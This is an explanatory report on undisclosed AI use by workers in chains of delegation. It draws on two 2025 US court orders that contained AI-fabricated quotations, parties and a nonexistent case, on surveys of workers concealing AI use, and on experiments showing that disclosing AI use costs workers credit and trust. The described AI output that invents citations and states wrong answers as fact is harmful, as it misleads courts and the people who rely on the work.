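# Responsibility When a Worker in a Chain of Delegation Uses AI Without Saying So

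## What undisclosed AI use does to a chain of delegation

To delegate is to give someone else work while still answering for the result. Most organised work depends on delegation. For example, a client hires a firm, which assigns the work to an employee, or a judge asks a law clerk for a draft. Generative AI has lengthened these chains, because the person who accepts the work can now pass part or all of it to a program such as ChatGPT and return the output under their own name without telling anyone further up the chain.

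The chain of delegation has three positions. The *principal* is the person or organisation that assigns the work and answers for it to others. The *middle agent* is the employee, contractor or colleague who accepts the work and gives some of it to an AI system. The AI system comes last. It has no money or licence to lose, so people bear the consequences of its mistakes. These people include *outsiders*, meaning customers, courts or members of the public who rely on the work or are harmed by it. *Undisclosed AI use* is AI use that the middle agent does not report to the principal, whether or not the tool was allowed.

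### Two withdrawn court orders

The problem appeared in the chambers of two US federal judges within a few weeks in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of the District of New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described their complaints in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that they were not alleged to have said, quoted earlier decisions in words that do not appear in them, and listed motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote, and in August he issued a new one that again refused to dismiss the suit.

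Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July against a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties and two defendants whom nobody had sued, quoted four phrases that appear nowhere in the act, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers objected within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one and removed the original from the public docket. Grassley (2025) complained in a letter to Wingate that he had dismissed the errors as "clerical".

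Grassley asked each judge which AI tools his chambers had used and how, but not whether the judge had known. Neals (2025) nevertheless wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against both a chambers ban and the law school's own policy. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public material from the docket. He did not say whether the clerk had told him or whether he had allowed it. By Neals's account, the New Jersey case involved undisclosed use. The Mississippi case may have too, but Wingate's letter is not enough evidence to call it concealment.

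Both judges said, in almost the same words, that the errors got out because an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. Neither identified who posted it. Wingate named "a lapse in human oversight" as the root cause. That is at best a partial explanation, because the corrected order also cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and the accidental posting of a draft cannot account for a false citation in its replacement. Mississippi Today reported in July 2025, in an article that News From The States carried, that its reporters had searched for the case and could not find it.

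The judges' changes afterwards differ more than their explanations do. Neals put his previously oral ban on generative AI in writing and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate announced no rule about AI. Instead, a second clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, the legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Neals's ban depends on obedience, and his intern had already disregarded two bans. Wingate's procedure should catch an invented case whether a person or an AI invented it, even if the clerk doesn't admit to using AI. But he still won't know who in his chambers is using AI, and printing the cases won't catch a plaintiff who never sued, so he has to rely on the second clerk for that. A ban is also hard to word. Both judges mentioned that their citation-checking software contains AI, and Neals had to distinguish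 drafting with generative AI from using research tools in which some AI is now unavoidable.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Being responsible for a piece of work can mean having to pay for the harm it does, having to answer to one's principal, being subject to professional discipline, or deserving moral blame. In these two cases, the four kinds of responsibility fell on different people, and some fell on nobody, although people often speak as if one person must bear them all.

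Outside the courts, someone harmed by a worker's mistake would usually seek compensation from the principal, since the law often makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not at fault (vicarious liability). American judges, however, are immune from damages suits over their rulings, so the people harmed by the errors bore the losses themselves. CorMedix's lawyers had to find the court's mistakes for it. The damage was greater in Mississippi. On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction that Wingate had gone on to grant and ordered the case moved to another judge. The state can again enforce the law that a group of teachers, professors, students and parents had sued to stop. These plaintiffs lost their injunction partly because of AI errors in drafting they had no hand in. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after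 judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the majority also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent.

Answering to one's principal is a matter between the people in the chain. The clerk answered to Wingate and the intern to Neals, and each judge reported "appropriate action" without describing it. The intern also answered, in a sense, to the law school, which told Neals that the intern had broken its rules.

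Professional discipline depends on the office or licence a person holds, and here the judges were better protected than the lawyers who appear before them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it has a basis in fact and law. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, explained in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that no similar rule binds judges. Bruce Green of Fordham pointed out that the judicial canons require competent and diligent work, and that an opinion citing nonexistent decisions fails on both counts, but he thought a sanction for one such lapse "highly unlikely". He has been right so far, as the Fifth Circuit took the case away from Wingate but imposed no penalty, although Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job". In another case on Wingate's docket,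 a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief.

Moral blame is harder to place. In a floor speech that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley compared the judges to a lawyer who tries to excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. "The buck stops with them," he said. He seems right about who must answer for a court order, but that doesn't mean the judges deserve all the blame, which depends on what each person knew and could have done. An intern who breaks a ban and keeps quiet has done something worse than a clerk who uses a tool the judge allows. Wingate has not said whether he allowed his clerk to use AI, so it is impossible to say how much blame the clerk deserves. The judges' share also depends on a disputed fact. The committee's introduction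 to the speech describes orders "that the judges approved", whereas both judges say the drafts went out before review. On the judges' account, their fault was in how they ran their offices, while the committee's account implies that they put their names to work they had not read carefully.

### Undisclosed and unapproved use

Neals's intern used a forbidden tool and did not disclose it. *Unapproved AI use*, also known as shadow AI, is the use of a tool that the organisation has not permitted, whether or not the worker reports it. Unapproved use and nondisclosure can each occur without the other. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas encourages his staff to use AI, on condition that they clear each new tool with him and check all AI-generated content through Westlaw or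 Lexis. His chambers and Neals's suggest an example of each combination of approval and disclosure, but only the intern's is an actual incident.

| | The worker tells the principal | The worker does not tell the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted tool** | A clerk drafts a chronology with a tool that Rodriguez has cleared, and marks it as AI work | A clerk uses the same cleared tool and hands in the chronology as the clerk's own |
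| **Forbidden tool** | An intern admits to having summarised a filing with a personal chatbot account | Neals's intern, who researched an opinion with ChatGPT |

A ban on tools addresses forbidden use (the bottom row of the table), while a duty to report addresses undisclosed use (the right-hand column). Disclosure matters more than permission for catching errors. A principal who learns that an intern used a forbidden chatbot can still check the work. But if the principal approved a tool months ago and has heard nothing since, they don't know which pages it produced.

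Workers who don't disclose their AI use aren't always trying to deceive. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains other judges on AI, told Bloomberg Government that student externs learned to write with these tools and may arrive in chambers "thinking that's fine". Official guidance did little to correct that belief. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley it had sent interim advice to all federal courts on 31 July, after both faulty orders had gone out. Under that advice, people who use AI or approve its use are accountable for all work done with it, but it recommended only that users consider whether to disclose their use, and to whom.

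### Why the principal does not find out

The middle agent knows how the work was produced, but the principal sees only the finished product. Economists call this gap *information asymmetry*. It has always existed in delegation, but principals used to be able to judge roughly how much care had gone into the work, since hasty work tended to look hasty. An invented quotation in a fluent AI draft looks exactly like a real one, and a judge can now infer very little about a clerk's effort from a polished draft. In both of the 2025 cases, nobody noticed a problem until an opposing party, which had its own reasons to read every line, found it.

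*Moral hazard* arises when the person who decides how much care to take does not bear the full loss from carelessness. Some invented numbers show how it works in a chain of delegation. Suppose that checking every source in an AI-written memo takes three hours, that an unchecked memo has a one-in-ten chance of containing a serious fabrication, and that each fabrication does harm equivalent to a hundred hours of work across everyone affected. The check takes three hours and saves ten on average, so it should be done. But if the worker bears only a fifth of the loss, in the form of an awkward conversation with the boss, the same three-hour check saves the worker only two hours on average, so the worker skips it.

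Let *c* be the cost of the check, *p* the probability of a serious error without it, *L* the total loss from such an error, and *s* the share of that loss that the worker bears. The check is worth making for everyone together whenever *c* is less than *pL*, but a self-interested worker makes it only when *c* is less than *spL*, so checks whose cost falls between *spL* and *pL* don't get made. AI increases the temptation to skip the check because it reduces the work of drafting much more than the work of verifying, which leaves verification as most of the labour still to be saved. A principal who knows about the AI use can do the check or demand proof of it, but one who doesn't know has no particular reason to do either.

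This model applies only to workers who understand the risk, and some do not. A person who has never caught a chatbot inventing a source may skip the check because they don't know it is needed. If so, making them bear a larger share of the loss will not help until somebody explains the danger.

### What the worker can hand over

How much a principal can correct afterwards depends on what the AI did. A reader with the sources can find errors in text the AI drafted, but has less to inspect when the AI made a judgement. If a manager asks a chatbot which six of forty applicants to interview, the list may contain no false statements and still be unfair or foolish. The line between drafting and judgement is easily blurred. Wingate maintained that his clerk's tool had only synthesised docket material and that the mistakes did not touch the "core legal reasoning". Smith was less sure, saying that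 the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. The Administrative Office's guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI, but a reader of a finished order has little way of telling whether someone did.

AI can also act through the worker's own accounts. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that month, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. An employee who connects a work mailbox to such an agent can have it send messages as well as draft them. A customer may then receive a message under the employee's name, perhaps with a promise or a price in it, that no supervisor had a chance to read first. An order that a supplier has already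 shipped is also harder to reverse than Neals's opinion, which he could withdraw within a day of learning of its faults.

Workers can now pass on whole jobs as well. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A freelancer who gives such a project to the model and sends the client the result will therefore match a professional's work about two times in five. The other three times, the client receives worse work and, not knowing that AI produced it, has no reason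 to check for its failures.

Part of the difficulty is *hallucination*, in which an AI system presents fabricated output as fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model that fails to answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, from November 2026, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of everything it writes, and a model that knows more will face fewer such questions. But the highest rate is almost fifteen times the lowest, so a principal who knows that a worker used AI, but not which model, still has only a vague idea of how closely to read.

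## How many workers use AI without saying so

Depending on the survey, between about a quarter and six in ten of the people who use AI at work have kept quiet about it. The estimates vary mostly because researchers asked different people about different acts. The researchers also could not verify the answers.

### The main surveys

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), for which 48,340 people in 47 countries filled in an online questionnaire between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. A University of Melbourne team ran the research independently, with money from the university and from KPMG, a professional services firm that advises companies on AI. Of the respondents, 32,352 were in work. Those who used AI at work answered a series of questions beginning "At your work, how often have you…", including two about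 concealment: "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own".

The headline result is that 57% had done such things, counting everyone who answered "rarely" or more. 55% admitted to one of the two acts and 61% to the other, so at least 61% must have done one or both, and the 57% looks like an average. The shares fall to 39% and 42% when only people who do it at least "sometimes" are counted. Neither question mentions a manager, so the answers also cover people who hid their AI use from colleagues or customers.

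Ivanti's *Reshaping Flexible Work* (2025) gives a lower figure. In February 2025 Ravn Research surveyed more than 6,000 office workers and 1,200 IT and security professionals for Ivanti. Of the office workers, 42% used generative AI at work, and 32% of people who used it said they were keeping it a secret. Ivanti presents the second number as a finding about "AI-driven productivity gains", so some of these workers may have told their employer about the tool but not about the hours it saved them. Ivanti also did not weight the results to match the make-up of the workforce.

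PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 38% of the office professionals surveyed had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing that AI had helped. Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 people between 9 and 20 April 2026, 500 of them in the United States and 250 each in Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. All worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The 66% in the title is the share who had used AI tools or services that they believed their company did not allow.

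Concealment may be becoming less common, at least in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, describes a survey of 2,037 working adults that Propeller Insights conducted for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. More workers may now be telling their managers. Some may also have come to see AI as an ordinary tool, like a spreadsheet, and answer no because they no longer think of using its output as "passing off", even though they haven't disclosed it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports the most openness, with 94% of American knowledge workers using AI at work and roughly three in four talking about it with their manager and peers.

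| Survey | Who answered | Act | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers who use AI, 47 countries | Hid AI use or presented AI output as own, ever | 57% | KPMG: advice, including on AI |
| Ivanti | Office workers who use generative AI | Keeping it a secret now | 32% | Software to manage and secure IT |
| PagerDuty | Office professionals at large companies | Shared AI-assisted work without disclosure, ever | 38% | Software for running IT operations with AI |
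| WalkMe, in Lichtenberg | Working adults, US | Passed off AI work as own | 32.5% | Software that helps companies adopt AI |
| Atlassian | Knowledge workers, US | Not open about use with manager and peers | About 25% | Software for teamwork |

### Why the figures disagree

Melbourne's 57% includes workers who used AI once without saying so as well as those who do it every day. Ivanti asked about the present, which probably explains much of the gap between its 32% and Melbourne's 57%. The Melbourne figures for people who conceal their use at least sometimes, 39% and 42%, are much closer to Ivanti's.

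It matters as much whether a figure is a share of AI users or of all workers. Ivanti's 32% is a share of users, who made up 42% of its office workers, so about 13% of all the office workers were keeping their use secret. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of working respondents never used AI intentionally at work. As a share of all working respondents, its 57% becomes roughly 42%, and its two figures for at least occasional concealment become 28% and 31%. Researchers also disagree on how many workers use AI. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption among American workers in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025, whereas a Gallup poll described in *AI at Work, Quantified* found that half had used AI at work at least a few times in a year. Atlassian's figure is 94%, but it covers only knowledge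 workers. If a third of users conceal their use, that is about one worker in eight on the first estimate and nearly one in three on Atlassian's.

The figures for unapproved use are the most confusing. PagerDuty's title attributes it to 66% of office professionals, but that is 66% of those who had ever used AI for work. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* then reported the same figure as two thirds of office workers "secretly using" banned tools. PagerDuty's own results show that much of this use was not secret. Of the workers who had used a forbidden tool, 53% received informal feedback about it and 48% faced a warning, disciplinary action or some other formal consequence, so someone in charge had evidently found out, though not necessarily from the worker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, cites an MIT study in which employees at more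 than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks. This larger figure counts companies rather than workers, and a company of thousands is included even if only one employee did so.

When Use.AI, which sells access to several AI models through one interface, surveyed adults about what they would do, nearly half said they would hide AI use in their work. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* points out that the company disclosed neither its sampling method nor a margin of error. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* reports a Gusto survey of actual behavior, in which 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors. In Novoresume's *The AI Workplace Audit*, only one worker in thirteen had lied about it to a manager who asked. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that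 most workers who conceal AI use don't mention it rather than lie about it.

Nearly all these sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Ivanti and PagerDuty sell software for keeping IT under control, so alarming numbers about hidden tools help their business. Use.AI gains if hiding AI use seems normal. These interests influence which percentages the sponsors put in headlines, though they don't make the percentages false.

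### The reasons workers give

Ivanti asked people who kept their AI use secret why they did so. The most common answer, at 36%, was that they liked having a "secret advantage". 30% worried that their job might be cut, and 27% did not want people to question their ability. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports that 24% in the same survey cited the poor public image of AI tools. Office workers also have a practical motive, since 52% agreed that their employer gives them more work when they work more efficiently.

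PagerDuty's respondents put more weight on other people's opinions. Among those who had used AI for work, 33% would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, 30% to avoid judgment from coworkers and 30% because company policy is restrictive, while 29% were unsure whether their use was allowed and 29% would not hide it at all. These respondents were saying what they would do, and most may never have hidden anything, so their answers are weaker evidence of motive than Ivanti's. But Ivanti's most common answer, having a secret advantage, may be overreported because it is more flattering than being afraid of looking incompetent.

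An employer can reassure a worker who hides AI use for fear of embarrassment, but reassurance doesn't help one who hides it to keep the time saved. That worker would lose that time by disclosing, whatever the employer thinks of AI.

Bans may add to the secrecy. "If employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing," Nicole Gillespie told HR Grapevine (2025). In the Melbourne survey, breaches such as uploading company information to public tools were most common among employees who reported a ban on generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). This is a correlation, and employers could be imposing bans after discovering breaches. More than half of workers (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

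### Asking about something people would rather not admit

People adjust their answers towards what others approve of, even in anonymous surveys. Psychologists call this *social desirability bias*, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that it may make their own figures too low. Because of this bias, an employee under pressure to adopt AI may exaggerate how much they use it while understating how often they hide it. In a survey by Omni Calculator, 10% of workers said they had falsely told someone at work that they used AI for a task, most of them once or twice.

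One remedy is to ask people about others' AI use. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tried this with 338 university students in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026). About 60% of the students reported using AI themselves, but the figure was about 90% when they were asked about their peers. A second group of students, shown these results and asked to explain the gap, mostly pointed to shame and to worries about seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimated that the true rate was much closer to 90% than to 60%, but said that only records of students' computer use could settle it.

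That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Imas described the second question as being about a "representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, the typical student uses it, and everyone asked about a typical friend could truthfully answer yes. A 90% figure is therefore compatible with a true rate of 60%. Students may also overestimate their peers' use because it is easier to notice a neighbour using a chatbot than not using one. The second group's explanations are plausible, but those students were guessing at other people's motives. The study is also about using AI, not about hiding that use from the person who assigned the work.

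A *list experiment* avoids guesses about friends. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk last week". The other reads the same four and a fifth, "I gave my manager AI-written work without saying so". Respondents report only how many statements are true, so no one has to reveal which ones apply to them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, the extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement, so researchers estimate that 40% of workers have done it. If only 25% admit to it when asked directly, the direct question underestimates the share by 15 percentage points.

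*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that the difference in averages is an unbiased estimate only if the added statement doesn't change how people judge the other four and people count honestly. A respondent for whom all five statements are true also loses the protection, because a total of five reveals that every statement is true. The method also needs large samples. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of about one statement in their totals, the 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Asking the same 1,000 people directly gives a margin of about 3 points, and a list experiment would need almost 17,000 respondents to match it. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, caution that indirect methods can also confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive.

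The Cheat Sheet, in *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, describes a paper from Japan that used indirect questions to estimate how many students cheated with ChatGPT. The estimate was nearly three times the rate students admitted to directly. A large study of undergraduates, which Kapoor discusses with a researcher at the University of California, also used indirect questions but found less AI cheating than earlier reports had suggested. The researcher called the numbers conservative, partly because the data were two years old and partly because students had to recognise that their use was against the rules. The same limit must apply to employees who have never read their company's AI policy, since no questioning technique can reveal a breach that the respondent doesn't know about.

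Workplace questionnaires can also leave out a relevant answer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, offered employees the answer "Yes, and follows it" to a question about AI policy, but no way to say that they knew the policy and ignored it. Usage logs would avoid some of these problems. However, a company's logs can show that an employee opened a chatbot but not whether the employee told anyone, and they don't cover personal devices, on which half of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI for work.

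### Freelancers and online task workers

A client may hire an agency that passes a job to a freelancer, who passes it to an AI system. The office surveys provide little evidence about chains of this length. Ivanti and PagerDuty sampled office workers, and PagerDuty sampled only those at large companies. Gillespie and colleagues included self-employed people, who made up 16% of their working respondents, but the 57% figure combines them with all the other workers.

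The rate among freelancers could be higher or lower than among office workers. Freelancers tend to work on their own machines with nobody nearby, and those who charge by the job keep the time they save. But a client who buys a finished translation for a fixed price may never have expected to hear how it was made, so the translator might not describe their silence as keeping a secret. It would be a mistake to apply a percentage from offices to an online task platform.

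### What a principal can infer

Ivanti's figures, the lowest of these estimates, imply that 13% of office workers are keeping their AI use secret. If those workers are spread randomly across teams, a manager with ten staff has about a three in four chance of having at least one. In practice they probably cluster, because colleagues share habits and rules, so some teams will have none and others several. Still, a manager who assumes that nobody on the team does this is probably wrong.

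That manager can't learn from the surveys how much of the work is affected, because they count people, not documents. Suppose four workers in ten sometimes conceal AI use. If each does so in one document out of ten, 4% of the team's documents contain undisclosed AI work. If each does so in every second document, the share is 20%, but the survey result is the same. The questionnaire *AI Use* comes closer to what a principal needs, because workers name their main uses of AI, such as writing code or editing documents, and then say whether their employer knows about each one.

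## Why workers keep quiet: what disclosure costs them

Workers who hide their AI use often say they fear what others would think of them. Researchers can test whether that fear is justified by showing people the same work, telling only some of them that AI helped make it, and comparing their judgments. A worker who loses credit, pay or trust by reporting AI use suffers a *disclosure penalty*. Most experiments have found one, but an experiment at Microsoft, where nearly all the engineers use AI themselves, did not.

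### The consulting-firm experiment

A manager in a consulting firm typically assigns a brief to a junior analyst and sees only the finished text. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues asked 92 managers to judge briefs that analysts had produced with or without ChatGPT. They told 43 managers which briefs involved ChatGPT and did not tell the other 49.

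The 49 managers could not tell which briefs involved ChatGPT. They suspected AI in 38 of the briefs that did (77.55%) and 36 of those that didn't (73.47%). If managers had no ability to tell the two apart, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about two times in three (p = 0.68). But they preferred the AI-assisted briefs, scoring them 0.389 points higher on a seven-point scale.

| | Managers who did not know the source | Managers who knew the source |
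|---|---|---|
| Quality advantage of AI-assisted briefs | 0.389 points | 0.170 points |
| Hours credited to AI-assisted briefs, compared with the others | 8% more | 27% fewer |
| Managers who thought AI had helped with a brief written without it | 73% | 44% |

The coefficients for hours apply to the logarithm of the hours that managers credited, so they have to be converted to percentages. The coefficient for AI assistance was 0.079 when managers did not know the source, and *e*^0.079 is about 1.08, or 8% more hours than for work done without AI. Disclosure lowered the coefficient by 0.387, to −0.308, and *e*^−0.308 is about 0.73, or 27% fewer hours. If a manager credited an analyst with ten hours for a brief written without AI, an AI-assisted brief would be credited with 10.8 hours by a manager who didn't know about the AI and 7.3 by one who did.

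HEC Paris, the business school where the researchers work, concluded in its press release that unregulated use of ChatGPT leads to "undervalued effort and hidden AI adoption". On this reading, analysts who disclose that they use ChatGPT get too little credit for their effort, so they stop disclosing it.

The second half of that is plausible, but "undervalued" is doubtful. Undervaluing effort means crediting less of it than there was, and ChatGPT saves time. If it saved the analysts more than 27% of their hours, even the managers who knew about it credited too many. Managers who didn't know made the clearer mistake of crediting extra hours to work that had probably taken fewer. Even if the lower figure is accurate, analysts have a reason to say nothing, because disclosure would lose them a quarter of their apparent hours in a business that bills by the hour and promotes people for diligence.

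The result on quality is weaker. Disclosure appeared to cut the advantage of the AI-assisted briefs by more than half, from 0.389 points to 0.170. But the difference of 0.219 has a standard error of 0.182, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.58 points to a rise of 0.14. The data are therefore consistent with disclosure wiping out the whole advantage, and also with it not lowering the analyst's marks at all. *GPT in the Loop* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, found that disclosing the use of GPT improved managers' evaluation of the content. So there is fair evidence that disclosure reduces the credit analysts get for effort, but no good evidence yet that it reduces the credit they get for quality.

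Managers also doubted honest denials of AI use. Of the 43 who were told, truthfully, that a brief was written without AI, 19 (44%) did not believe it. If that figure is comparable with the 73% suspicion among managers who were told nothing, the denial helped, but not much. This is to be expected, since such a denial is easy to make and the listener can't check it. An analyst who spends a weekend writing a brief by hand therefore has less to gain both from avoiding AI and from being honest about it.

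The analysts used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably write a better brief and save the analyst more time, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one. The nearest recent evidence from consulting is *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (Mizrak, Mert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 564 employees of consulting and professional-service firms in Türkiye. Anxiety about disclosure and fear of seeming less competent were the strongest predictors of hidden use, and employees with adequate official tools hid their use less. These are correlations, and the anxiety may partly result from hiding AI use.

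### Judging the person as well as the work

Yang and colleagues asked about a document, but other researchers have asked what people think of its author. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, also described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

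Workers were right to expect harsher judgment for using AI. When 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees, they rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those who got help from a colleague or no help at all. The comparison with a colleague shows that observers were not simply marking down anyone who needed help. The penalty held across 384 different descriptions, which varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

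All of these judges were strangers forming a first impression. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker where the evaluator already knows the person. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years has better evidence of whether they are lazy than one mention of ChatGPT, but a client hiring a freelancer for the first time has no such history to go on. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, points out that public reviews and platform scores strongly affect a freelancer's chances of getting more work, so one client's bad impression can reach every later client.

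People also trust a worker less after the worker discloses using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this in thirteen experiments, with tasks from data analysis to creative work and with supervisors, subordinates and professors among the people disclosing. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports over 5,000 participants, and the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20% in different settings. Trust fell even when the worker said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output.

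The penalty also appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an employer may not remove the stigma by making everyone disclose. Even when workers have no choice about disclosing, the reader still learns that AI had a part in the work, and that seems to be enough to cause the penalty.

Schilke and Reimann try to explain why in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They first analysed written interviews in which people described their misgivings about AI use, then ran an experiment and a replication. Their example is a human resources manager who discloses that she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may think that this isn't how people normally hire (*typicality*), that she is avoiding the effort her job requires (*commitment*), and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement (*authenticity*). In their model, each doubt leads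 to the next, and the last lowers trust. The order is hard to establish, since people may well have all three doubts at once. But the second doubt matches Yang and colleagues' finding that managers who learn that the analyst used ChatGPT credit the analyst with less work.

Outsiders react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The study did not include doctors who left AI unmentioned as a comparison, so part of the gap may come from people favoring doctors who promise never to use it. Either way, a clinic whose doctors use AI has its own commercial reason not to advertise it.

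### A penalty that workers will pay to avoid

Most of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary people. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) measured what real workers do when money depends on someone's opinion of them. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images for $10. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would review the results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay.

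Some workers knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. Others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched less, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and was less accurate, at 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

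This happened even though the employer had supplied the AI and every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge candidates on their expected accuracy at the same AI-assisted task. Workers in a third group also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, but this made no difference. To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether his public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had relied on AI.

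Almog then had returning workers take the specialist's role. Their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they would be paired with, so they had every reason to ignore how that person had reached the answers. They still penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The workers' fear was reasonable, since they judged others as they expected to be judged.

The result is awkward for a principal, because workers whose AI use was visible used a helpful tool less and did worse work. These workers had no way to conceal their use. Workers who can hide the tool could keep the accuracy and avoid the judgement. The tool in this experiment gave recommendations and did not write text, so the numbers don't apply to a consultant with a chatbot, but the motive probably does.

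### Where AI use is ordinary

The penalty for using AI depends on who is judging and what the task is. In the third experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. They were paid according to how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred the daily users. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared and AI users came out slightly ahead when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails.

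Software engineers show the same split. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had engineers at a large Chinese technology company review identical code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Nearly all of the drop came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Their ratings fell by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with a negligible 0.02 among adopters. Only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI, so the non-adopters' ratings counted for more in the average.

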